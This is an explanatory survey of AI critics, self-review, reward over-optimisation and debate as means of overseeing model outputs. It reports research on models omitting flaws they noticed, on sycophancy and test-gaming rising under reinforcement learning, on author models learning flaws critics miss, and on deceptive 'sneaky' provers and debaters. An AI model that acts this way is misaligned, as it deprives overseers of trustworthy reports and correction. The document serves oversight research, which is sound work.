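Suppose a model answers addition problems correctly 60% of the time (G). If it answers each problem twice, independently, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time and only one is right 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers matters only in these mixed pairs, and always choosing correctly would give 84% accuracy. If choosing by the model's own ratings gives the right answer in three out of four mixed pairs, accuracy (D) is $36 + 36 = 72\%$. If choosing by its critiques does so in two out of three, accuracy (C) is $36 + 32 = 68\%$. The GD gap is 12 points, the GC gap 8 and the CD gap 4.

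Having a model choose between answers to the same question also prevents a misleading result. A model could do well at predicting which answers are wrong just by recognising hard questions, but this wouldn't help it choose between two answers to one question.

Saunders and colleagues found positive GD and GC gaps on every task the models could do at all, so both ratings and critiques improved the answers. The CD gap varied by task. Besides the earlier results on addition and summaries, critiques did better than ratings on multiple-choice questions about a passage and worse on logic puzzles.

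The comparison slightly favours critiques, because the critic can name a flaw it is unsure about and the person will reject it if it is wrong. The ratings get no such help, so their lead on summaries is more striking. But that lead may not come entirely from flaws the model knows about and doesn't mention. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tended to have flaws, and rate a summary down without detecting a flaw in it.

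Newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes note a flaw while reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a maths problem that gave two contradictory amounts of yarn. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction while reasoning, picked an interpretation and answered without mentioning it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the reasoning detected a faulty premise that the final answer did not report. These mistakes were in the user's request, but a model reviewing its own work could plausibly drop objections in the same way. This should be easier to fix than the gap of 2022, because the model has already written the objection and a developer can train or prompt it to include the objection in its answer.

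### Codex reviewing Codex

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so its deployment shows self-review in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse on its own code. It could also mean that people put less effort into code they didn't write, or that they abandon an agent's pull request more readily. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ, and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so a reviewer that overlooked half of Codex's typical bugs could have the same 46%.

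The experiment with computation budgets described above came closer to measuring missed bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex looked for bugs that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's own code. Its recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, and fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank.

Codex may have trouble finding the kinds of mistakes it makes. Alternatively, bugs in model-written code may be harder for any reviewer to find, as Mahmud's hardware tests suggested when reviewers missed models' real bugs more often than planted ones. Running another company's reviewer on the same code would help to separate these explanations, but the post reports no such test. The experiment also probably overstates the reviewer's ability. An earlier model from the same company found the bugs, so the test excludes any that both models miss.

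### Errors that every reviewer misses

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, all three miss

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are errors that none of them can see. Those make up 15% of all errors, and no number of reviewers will catch them. Each reviewer misses another 15% by chance, out of the 85% that are visible, which is a miss rate of about 17.6% on those. All three miss

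$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.176^3 \approx 15.5\%$$

| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

When reviewers share blind spots, the second still catches a good part of what the first missed, but the third and later ones add very little. Repeated runs of a single model seem to follow this pattern. In Kong and colleagues' test, one pass missed 23% of flawed proofs and eight passes missed 15%. If shared blind spots explain this, about two-thirds of the proofs missed by one pass would be missed however many passes were run.

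Engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, in which a system runs several separately written versions of a program so that one can compensate for another's faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that correlated failures rule out the ideal case but don't necessarily make the extra versions useless. Likewise, in the table, three reviewers with shared blind spots still miss only about half as much as one.

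#### How alike models' mistakes are

A reviewer built on a different model helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

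Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

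Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. This matters for review because models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. When nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the answering models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

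These numbers measure how often two models pick the same wrong option, not how often they overlook the same bug, so they can't be used directly in the blind-spot formula. Some wrong options are probably tempting enough to mislead people too. Both studies also used models that are now old, but their results give a reason to doubt that reviewers will become more independent as models improve.

### Fresh context, a different model or tools

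#### Fresh context

The simplest remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation, where it doesn't see the work as its own earlier message. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software projects and then rate them. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own previous message and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one message. The models mostly overrated their wrong patches. The wrong patches failed the benchmark's own tests, so they were probably easier to reject than those in Shen and colleagues' study, which had all passed them.

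Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. The bias largely disappeared when models rated someone else's patch in the same format. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on a stock set of examples could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get about 0.9 in use.

Starting a new conversation removes a model's leniency towards its own answer, but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted errors into either a model's own answer or the user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. But when Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The test can't show whether the models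 lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or failed to use it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a modest benefit from reviewing work in a new session, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the session that produced the work, a difference that chance could explain. A second review in the same session did worse, at 21.7%. Song had first reported that a new session was clearly better than a single same-session review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. The planted errors weren't the model's own mistakes, so the test may understate how much a new session helps with real self-review.

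#### A different model

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote programs for 116 competition problems and reviewed each other's drafts as well as their own. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
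|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts a good deal, and Opus improved them only a little more (six further programs out of 116). When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed three and broke 13 that had worked. Since the reviewers rewrote the code, the experiment measures programming skill as well as skill at finding flaws. It still suggests that a reviewer's strength matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer. Opus writing alone gave the best result, at about half the cost of adding its review to a GPT-5.5 draft.

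Song's later study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether different models find different errors in the same 30 pieces, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When the same model wrote two reviews, both caught 52% of the planted errors that at least one caught, compared with 37–46% when different models wrote them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work.

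#### Tools

According to *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback. Test results are such feedback because they don't depend on what the reviewer believes about the code. Suppose a user wants halves rounded up, so that 2.5 becomes 3. Python's `round(2.5)` returns 2. A model that believes it returns 3 will use it and miss the bug however often it rereads the line. If the model writes and runs a test that expects 3, the test fails and exposes the error.

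Tools help less when the model has misunderstood the request. If it thinks the user wants halves rounded to the nearest even number, it will write a test that checks whether 2.5 rounds to 2, and its code will pass. A different model may read the request correctly and catch the error.

A new conversation costs almost nothing, so it is a sensible default, as is running code wherever a test can settle the question. A second model costs more, and its value depends on which errors it catches that the first one misses. A team can measure this on bugs found without either model's help, such as those users reported. In Yang and colleagues' code-review study, Opus 5 missed 36% of the bugs that had escaped human review and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 51%. If those misses were independent, the pair would miss 18%. If GPT-5.6 Sol caught nothing that Opus 5 had missed, the pair would still miss 36%.

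## What happens when the author model is trained to satisfy the critic

A critic can also supply the reward for training the model whose work it reviews, as Shao and colleagues' critic did for proofs. This is risky because training rewards any change that leads the critic to report fewer flaws, whether the author model fixes its flaws or writes ones the critic can't detect.

Suppose half of an author model's programs are flawed, and the critic has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The critic passes 90% of the sound programs and 20% of the flawed ones, or 55% overall, and 18% of the programs it passes are flawed. Training then raises the pass rate to 80%. If the critic's recall is unchanged, only about 14% of the programs are now flawed, including fewer than 4% of those that pass. But the pass rate would also reach 80% if half the programs were still flawed and the critic's recall on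 them had dropped to 30%, and then 44% of the programs that pass would be flawed. A developer can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the programs have improved or the critic is missing more flaws.

### Why selection finds the critic's mistakes

A decent critic ranks ordinary outputs roughly in order of quality, so keeping the ones it scores highest improves the work at first. The critic also overrates a few outputs, and these sit near the top of its ranking. The more candidates the author model writes, the more likely the highest-scoring one is to be overrated. Beyond some point, further selection mostly favors outputs the critic overrates, and real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

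In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs and describes the scores as a misspecified reward. A critic that grades the outputs can play the same role.

| Output | Chance that the model writes it | True quality | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

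Each score is 60% true quality and 40% another feature that should not be rewarded, and C has a lot of that feature. On the model's ordinary outputs, the score correlates with quality at 0.88, so a developer who tested this critic on a random sample would probably be happy with it.

Now let the model write $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score. C wins whenever it appears, A wins if it appears and C doesn't, and B wins only if every output is B. The average quality of the winner is therefore

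$$0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6 \times 0.49^n$$

| Outputs written | Chance that C wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Gans puts the quality of a single output at 0.743 and the limit under ever stronger optimisation at 0.4. His numbers imply that quality peaks at four outputs and is worse than that of a single output with 19 or more, even though the score keeps rising.

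A small error by the critic is enough to make selection fail. The critic scores C only 0.02 higher than A, and C appears once in 50 outputs. If it had scored C at 0.61, more selection would have pushed average quality towards 0.9. Reinforcement learning leads to the same failure, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, until C is no longer rare.

### The measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Using human raters would have required too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised author models against those smaller reward models. True quality rose and then fell, both when they picked the best of $n$ outputs and when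 they used reinforcement learning (RL).

They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised author model and the original. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The formulas that fitted were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. On the best-of-$n$ curve, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to the best of 1,000 outputs, then checked its predictions up to the best of 60,000.

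Bigger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. An author model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger author did not exploit the reward model more. That comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

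Random noise in the reward model's scores makes quality rise more slowly than the score. If the noise has half the variance of true quality, about two-thirds of a rise in the score is real. When quality falls, it is mainly because the author model produces outputs unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers tend to be better will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

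How much optimisation a reward model can stand depends on its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation adds no quality and risks losing some. Data is an expensive way to raise the ceiling. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles $\log M$, which lifts the ceiling by about 40%, though the exact figure depends on how well comparisons on one question carry over to others.

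In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the formula fitted well even when noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments did not test the formula with human preferences or by training an author model.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fits methods that train the author model directly on people's choices. Correcting these methods' bias towards long answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

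All of these experiments used models that return a number, whereas a critic writes out its reasons. This difference matters less than it might seem, because nobody reads every critique during training, and only the score derived from each critique affects the author model.

### Authors that became more convincing

In the experiment described at the start, Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. They also measured how often raters accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

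| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The reward model trained on the same task produced the smallest rise in approval and the largest rise in errors, after which the raters did worse than chance. This may be because a reward model that predicts raters closely also captures what they overlook. If so, making a critic agree more with people could make it a more dangerous training signal on work that people judge badly.

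In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for behaviors including sycophancy and gaming. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and a gaming model passes the visible tests without solving the programming problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6%, and its gaming rate from 3.8% to 56.9%.

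Yet the model also became more useful. Its helpfulness score rose from 44.8 to 79.2, and the share of problems on which it passed hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. A developer who tracked only those two numbers would have called the training a success. Bad habits also spread between tasks, as when a model trained only to game code became 22.5% more sycophantic.

Other kinds of reward cause the same problem in training coding agents. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), studied four: tests for general programming, a rubric (a list of criteria) for web pages and other frontend work, users' judgements for everyday agent tasks, and an agent that checks long tasks. They conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as the author model improves. The model may learn to exploit the reward, or the reward may saturate, meaning nearly every output scores well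 and the score no longer guides training.

The Qwen team go further and argue that for today's coding agents, producing a plausible solution has become easier than checking one. The case for critics assumes the opposite, although critics only need a stated flaw to be easier to check than to find. Better-designed checks suppressed the exploitation and improved results on internal and public benchmarks. Still, four cases at one company are limited evidence for a rule about every fixed reward, and outsiders can't examine the internal benchmarks.

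### What the defences achieve

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on the same models. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Gaming rate | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
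| With the average score of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With a reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

No defence reduced either bad behaviour to its original level. The researchers developed the auditor and also ran the rival methods themselves, which usually favours the new method.

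#### Stopping early

The penalty in the table limits how far training can move the author model from its starting point. It reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early in Gans's example means stopping at four outputs, but a developer can't know that four is the right number without measuring true quality, which the critic was meant to make unnecessary.

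#### Refreshing the critic

Developers can collect new judgements on the author model's latest outputs and retrain the critic on them. In the example, people would see C more often, mark it down, and the next critic would score it below A. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final quality. Going from one round to four adds about $1.4\,\beta d$, and it takes 16 rounds to add the same amount again. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

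In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, retraining the reward model once, on exploits that another model had found, removed about three-quarters of the added sycophancy and under half of the added gaming. The Qwen team also favour retraining and say that checks have to develop along with the author model. But retraining helps only if the people providing the new judgements notice the problem. Wen and colleagues' raters confidently approved wrong answers, and a critic retrained on their labels would learn to approve them too.

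#### Holding critics out of training

A held-out critic, one that plays no part in the reward, can independently score samples of the author model's work. If the training critic's scores rise and the held-out critic's do not, the author model has probably learned something specific to the training critic. The reward can also use several critics at once. In Gans's example, a second critic that agreed about A but gave C 0.40 would bring C's average score down to 0.52, and A would win.

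Using several critics works only if they make different mistakes. A second critic that also overrated C would change nothing. The previous section described how often strong models share their errors. Averaging reward models removed about half of the added sycophancy and less than a third of the added gaming in the table. Beigi and colleagues tested a method that looks for disagreement between reward models, and attribute its misses to biases the models had picked up from the same training data.

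A held-out critic also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers run 50 versions of the training and ship the model that the critic scores highest, they are selecting partly for flaws the critic misses.

#### Work that a weaker checker can follow

An author model can also earn reward for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger prover model in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role, for wrong ones that the verifier accepted. They repeated the cycle, training each new verifier on what the provers had written.

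The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had judged solutions during training. But training an author model only to get correct answers could make its solutions harder to check.

Grade-school maths is a favourable case because the answers are known, so the researchers could reward the helpful prover only for correct solutions. Without known answers, the author model can again be rewarded for wrong work that the verifier accepts. The method also trains the sneaky prover to deceive, and people became worse at judging its solutions.

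#### Adding executed tests

For code, developers can require a program to pass its tests before the critic's score counts. In Gans's example, a test that always rejects C removes the problem, while one that rejects nine out of ten versions of C only allows more optimisation before the problem returns. With the second test, the best of 100 outputs has an average quality of 0.81, compared with 0.47 without it, but with 1,000 outputs the average falls back to 0.47.

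Formal verification is a much stronger check, because the verifier accepts a program only with a proof that it meets its specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training that used a verifier as the main source of reward. The author model's success rate on new problems rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on the DafnyBench benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. The researchers still added an integrity audit whose verdict overrides the verifier's, evidently because they did not think the verifier's approval was safe to optimise against by itself. A proof also can't show that the specification is what the user wanted, and no equivalent of formal verification exists for most arguments or for conclusions drawn from experiments.

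#### Auditing the reward

Beigi and colleagues' auditor tries to recognise when a high score is undeserved. They first train a model called the hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The auditor, a small classifier, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an output is good for real reasons. The hacker earns extra reward for outputs that get past the auditor, and the auditor keeps training on the hacker's latest ones. The researchers then train the actual author model with the reward

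$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ sets how severe the correction is. With $\gamma = 1$, an output that scores 2 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.2. The formula assumes positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise the reward.

With the auditor, training added only 2.3 points of sycophancy instead of 33.5, and 14.6 points of gaming instead of 53.1, with almost no loss of usefulness. But the auditor's examples of good outputs came from human preferences that the researchers had checked against a known measure of success for each task, and such checks are hard to do for open-ended work. The auditor also stays fixed while the author model trains. The researchers argue that practice against an evasive hacker makes it robust, but the author model could presumably find its mistakes too in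 a long enough training run.

#### Separate critics for training and for users

OpenAI separates the critics that grade Codex during training from the reviewer it ships, partly because false alarms matter less in training. Trębacz and colleagues add that a training critic can have extra information about the task, so it can check precisely whether the code follows instructions. The shipped reviewer often has to guess what a developer meant by an unclear request.

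Over-optimisation is the other reason. An author model trained too hard against a critic may write overly cautious or stylised code, which Trębacz and colleagues expect would frustrate users and make later review worse. If the same critic also reviewed the finished code, it would tend to approve whatever the author model had learned to get past it. Separate training reduces this risk, but the Codex author and reviewer are still the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the training critic.

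### Signs that it is happening

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but say that no clean direct measurement exists. One indirect sign comes from comparing how often developers act on the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and on human code, as described in the previous section. This comparison covers only the bugs that the reviewer reports, so it could stay the same even if Codex learned to hide more bugs from the reviewer.

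A shift in which qualities separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones is another warning sign. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that compares answers along three dimensions, roughly helpfulness against wordiness, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The method tracks how much of the variation between answers falls on each dimension during training. If the shares start equal and one dimension later accounts for 80%, the author model is probably exploiting it. The method then gives that dimension less weight and tightens the limit on how much training can change the author model.

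After a correction for length, an 8-billion-parameter author model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while one trained with an ordinary single score won 41.9%. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The three dimensions also come from the preference data, so Umer and colleagues' monitor can't detect an exploit that affects something those preferences didn't capture.

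Several cheaper signs need no special reward model:

- The critic's score keeps rising while hidden tests, a held-out critic or expert grades stay flat or fall.
- Outputs get steadily longer, more cautious or more alike in style.
- Nearly everything passes, so the critic no longer separates good work from bad.
- The critic catches fewer flaws planted in the author model's newest work than it caught in its older work.
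- Raters approve more of the work but make more errors on items with known answers.

Each can have an innocent cause. A pass rate near 100% may mean that the author model has mastered the task, and planted flaws may be easier to catch than the ones the author model now makes. The most direct test is to have experts look for flaws in a random sample of the work the critic passed. In the example at the start of this section, where training had raised the pass rate to 80%, an expert who checked 30 of the passed programs would find about one flawed program if the author model had improved, and about 13 if it had only learned to get past the critic. The sample can be small because the expected counts are so far apart, but the expert has to be able to see flaws that the critic missed.

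## Criticising arguments: single critiques and debate

Most arguments have no test suite or formal verifier that could catch an author model's tricks. A critique of an argument is itself an argument, and the judge, whether a person or a weaker model, may believe the wrong one. Consider a made-up example:

> A town lowered its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Road injuries fell from 200 to 170 the next year. The lower limit therefore made the roads safer.

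Suppose injuries also fell by 15% in nearby towns that kept the old limit, so the figures don't support the conclusion. A judge who doesn't know this could get help in three ways.

- **A single critique:** the critic points out the fall in the nearby towns, and the judge decides whether that is true and whether it matters. A critic that falsely claimed the police had changed how they record injuries would sound just as plausible.
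- **A lone adviser:** one model argues for one answer and nobody replies. It might say that slower cars cause less serious injuries, which is true, and the judge never hears about the nearby towns. Researchers call this set-up consultancy.
- **A debate:** the author replies to the critic that the nearby towns had improved their crossings that year. The critic answers that only one of the five had, and that injuries fell just as much in the other four. The judge now has one narrow fact to check.

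Researchers often use a lone adviser as the baseline for debate, and many of them make it defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with it is then right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. An adviser that chooses its own answer is a fairer baseline, because a judge who always agrees with it is right as often as the adviser is.

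### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by having them debate each other. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested by experiment in each setting.

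The formula for critiques given at the start described an answer against which no critique holds up. Debate adds a reply $R$ by the author. If $H = 1$ means that the judge sides with the author, a good answer exists when

$$\exists A \;\; \forall C \;\; \exists R : \; H(Q, A, C, R) = 1$$

In words, the author has an answer to every objection. Each further turn adds a step to the formula and, in theory, lets the same judge settle harder questions.

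Debate can reduce the judge's work, as an example about prime numbers shows. Suppose an author model overstates the number of primes below a million. The critic asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to the claimed total, so at least one of them is also wrong, and the critic asks for the same split of that half. After about 20 halvings, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

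In a first experiment, the judge was a weak image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues note that debate only works if the evidence revealed cannot be a lie. In the speed-limit example, a critic could win by inventing the nearby towns' figures if the judge did not look them up.

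### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

The critic in the prime-number debate has to know the true count for each half. Otherwise, it may be sure the total is wrong but not know which half to attack. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix.

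Suppose an author splits the argument for a false claim into 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and each step takes a day to check. The critic knows there is an error but has only a 1% chance of finding it by picking a step at random. The author can truthfully say that any particular step is probably fine. The judge can't distinguish this from a sound argument with 100 difficult steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. The author (the prover) splits its argument into smaller claims, and the critic (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. The author must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake in the probabilities, the critic wins.

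In the 100-step argument, the critic can give every step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The author can't gain by objecting to a step at random, because 99 of the 100 steps are true and 99% is right on average.

However, some sound arguments lose too. If all 100 steps are true, the critic can still give each one 99%, an error too small for the author to demonstrate, and the conclusion again drops to 37%. An honest author therefore needs an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, a property called stability. An argument from ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which are enough, is stable. If each piece is 90% likely to hold, the conclusion is 99.8% likely, and lowering each to 85% only reduces that to 99.0%.

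The paper proves that an honest author with a stable argument can beat any critic. An honest critic wins on average against a flawed argument, stable or not, using computation comparable to the author's. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the judge can settle the small claims at the end.

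### Early experiments with hidden texts

Much of the early evidence came from reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could see a passage and the judge could not. In one such study, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when a human judge heard only one adviser, many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

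In these experiments, debate both brought out parts of the text that the judge couldn't read and tested the reasoning. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question itself. Someone reviewing an argument can usually read all of it, so the second study is closer to the critic's job.

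### One critique against a full debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared all three set-ups on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A strong model answered each question, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The lone adviser defended its own answer, while the critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

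The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with the lone adviser. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of correctly judged cases in which the judge worked through the claims itself instead of summarising what it was told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, lone adviser | Judge checked, debate |
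|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and it made no significant difference to the last two. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

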